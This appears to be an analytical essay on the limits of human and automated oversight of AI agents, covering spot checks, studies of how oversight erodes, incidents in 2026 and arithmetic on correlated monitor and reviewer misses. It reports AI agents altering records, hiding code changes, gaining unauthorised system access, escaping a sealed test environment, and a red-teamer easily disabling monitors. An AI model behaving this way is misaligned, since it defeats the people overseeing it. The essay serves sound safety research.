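Unpredictable checks are also worth more than the inequality *pL* > *c* implies, because it includes only the failures that a check catches. If a model behaves better when a check is likely, random checks also reduce *p* on the runs that nobody checks.

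It is uncertain how often current models behave this way in real work. In simulated workplaces, Anthropic found cases of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Because its researchers searched widely for such cases, the findings don't show how common the behaviour is. In October 2026 METR recommended that companies treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security, because AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour. A supervisor who reads a log that the agent can edit would have the same problem as the Royal Majesty's officers, who plotted the ship's position each hour from the faulty receiver.

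### Two accounts of how oversight wears away

Carlucci and colleagues, who include researchers from the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, studied how loss of control of AI could arise from the organisation around an internal coding agent. Most discussion of the subject is about models with bad goals. They define loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. They applied three safety engineering methods to an imaginary company based on public documents.

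The first method is to look for missing parts in a plan. In the published safety frameworks, the researchers found a named role with authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but none with authority to cut it back. The second is to consider how an instruction could fail even if someone gives it correctly. For example, an order to stop an agent might arrive after the damage because it had to go through an approval procedure.

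The third method asks how ordinary variation in people's work could add up to an accident although nothing has broken. It produced four patterns:

- **Controls drift in the same direction.** Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything and leave review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible, but all of them respond to the same pressures, so several safeguards weaken together.
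- **A new model arrives overnight.** The monitoring and the review rules still suit the old one.
- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** Its code, tests and documentation accumulate until people judge its new work by its old work, including any systematic errors.
- **Reviewers read the explanation with the code.** They confirm that the code does what the agent claims it was meant to do, and don't judge it independently.

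The drift pattern is Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop at company scale. Removing a rule that never catches anything resembles not checking a gauge that never moves, and it may be just as justified. The danger comes when staff make many such decisions separately and nobody considers their combined effect.

The analysis has weaknesses. The third method is meant for observing how people work, but the researchers had only documents about how people are supposed to work. They don't estimate how likely or serious any pattern is, and a language model suggested some of the candidate patterns, which they then reviewed. They didn't test their claim that even a careful reviewer would be swayed by the agent's explanation. Kunar's finding that people miss fewer cancers if they search before seeing the computer's marks makes that claim plausible.

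One of their premises is already out of date. They relied on descriptions from Anthropic and OpenAI of monitoring after a session, so a warning could come after the code was already in use. By August, Anthropic was also screening each action before it was taken. The third method also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it can't cover a model that adapts its behaviour to avoid the monitor.

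A company could find out whether the patterns are real. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to permissions, the time between an alert and a response, and the quality of a sample of reviews. They also suggest that companies publish summaries and show the full data to an auditor in confidence.

Mitchell and colleagues make the bolder claim that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. Much of their argument is the same as Bainbridge's, that people who delegate their work get less practice at the thinking that oversight requires. Their paper also describes a feedback loop that was absent from the industrial controllers of 1983, which did not learn from their operators. Developers train AI models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach later models the wrong lessons.

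The claim that people's abilities decline is the weakest step in the argument. Some of the evidence comes from chatbot users, including a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, which measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That is weak evidence about whether a senior researcher can find a fault in a training run. The colonoscopy studies are closer to the case of experienced professionals, but their results conflict. To support the claim properly, someone would have to test researchers on planted faults before and after a year of working with agents.

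Mitchell and colleagues also argue that tests before release can't anticipate everything an agent might do, so a person needs to supervise it as it runs. Software can do some of that supervision, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, software recognised dangerous commands far better than people did. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that someone must then supervise the software, and that this person will need the same abilities.

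Their remedies include deliberate pauses at important moments, displays that help a supervisor catch up, job rotation, and regular practice of the underlying skills. A few pauses might work better than constant prompts if the company chose the moments well. Trębacz and colleagues found that users who tire of interruptions switch to modes with fewer restrictions. Rotation would do nothing about the drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe, because a rested reviewer would still apply last year's rules.

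### The incidents of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. These are not necessarily cases of experts who had stopped watching.

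Anthropic gives other causes: a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. In the July cases, an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was not.

The account describes gaps in supervision. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, and although it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, it generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. But the company had set up the work this way, so the gaps don't show that employees neglected runs they had been asked to watch. The account also doesn't establish what the company could have known about the risk beforehand, so we can't tell from it whether the company checked too little.

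Some reviewers mistakenly dismissed automated monitors' flags on training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. Anthropic hypothesizes that flawed environments contributed to the incidents. Complacency is only one possible reason for the dismissals. Problems were arising faster than the company could filter or fix them, which suggests overload. If most flags were false alarms, dismissing a doubtful one might have been reasonable. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how long the reviewers spent on each flag and how often the flags were correct.

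Anthropic is also building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The company doesn't say whether anyone has done so. Vetting employees for loyalty doesn't prevent such accidents, because loyal employees can choose the wrong setting just as easily as disloyal ones.

At OpenAI, agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Even diligent checks of the settings would not have revealed the flaw, though a person watching the run might have stopped it. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. But a finding of complacency would need facts about the staff, such as who was assigned to watch, what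 their screens showed and how often they looked.

More evidence should follow. Anthropic is still analysing its incidents and plans to work with METR on an independent review. OpenAI says it will regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released the first six in September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If such reports recorded what the supervisors saw as well as what the models did, researchers could begin to count how often supervisors catch or miss this behaviour.

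### Why a human reviewer adds less than expected

Anthropic's response to the incidents was to add layers of protection, and people are often one of the layers. If a monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and a human reviewer misses 40 per cent, it seems that only 4 per cent should get past both:

0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04.

As with two pilots, this is correct only if their misses are independent. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful actions are obvious and 100 look innocent. The monitor misses 18 of the obvious ones and 82 of the innocent-looking ones, which makes 100 in all. The reviewer, working alone, would miss 35 per cent of the obvious ones and 85 per cent of the others, or 400 in all. The overall miss rates are still 10 and 40 per cent. But the actions that get past the monitor are mostly the ones that also fool the reviewer, so the number that get past both is

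18 × 0.35 + 82 × 0.85 ≈ 76.

That is nearly twice the 40 given by the simple multiplication. If the reviewer also relaxes because of the monitor, and his miss rates rise to 70 and 95 per cent, about 91 actions get through, so he adds very little.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 100 |
| Monitor and reviewer, if their misses were independent | 40 |
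| Both find the same actions hard to recognise | 76 |
| The reviewer also checks less because of the monitor | 91 |
| The reviewer sees only what the monitor flags | 100 |
| The reviewer sees only flags, and wrongly dismisses one in ten | 190 |

In the last two rows, the reviewer can't catch anything the monitor missed, because he never sees it. He can only reduce the number of problems caught, by overruling the monitor when it was right, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with the training environments. A company may still want him there, since somebody has to decide what to do about real problems and keep false alarms from stopping useful work. But it shouldn't count on him to catch what the monitor missed.

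The same applies to the 50 or so transcripts a week that reach a person from Anthropic's second monitor. They all come from the 100,000 that the monitor flagged, so even a careful reader won't see the transcripts it didn't flag.

A second safeguard adds more protection if it uses different information from the first. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR judged that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming, the counterpart of a model's written reasoning. Similarly, human reviewers could judge a code change before reading the agent's explanation or the monitor's score.

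Reviewers could also read some transcripts that the monitor did not flag, though a random sample will seldom include a rare failure. If one unflagged transcript in 10,000 contained a harmful action, a reviewer who read 50 at random each week would come across one about every four years. Planting harmless imitations of such actions would show much sooner how many the monitor and the reviewer each miss, and whether they miss the same ones.
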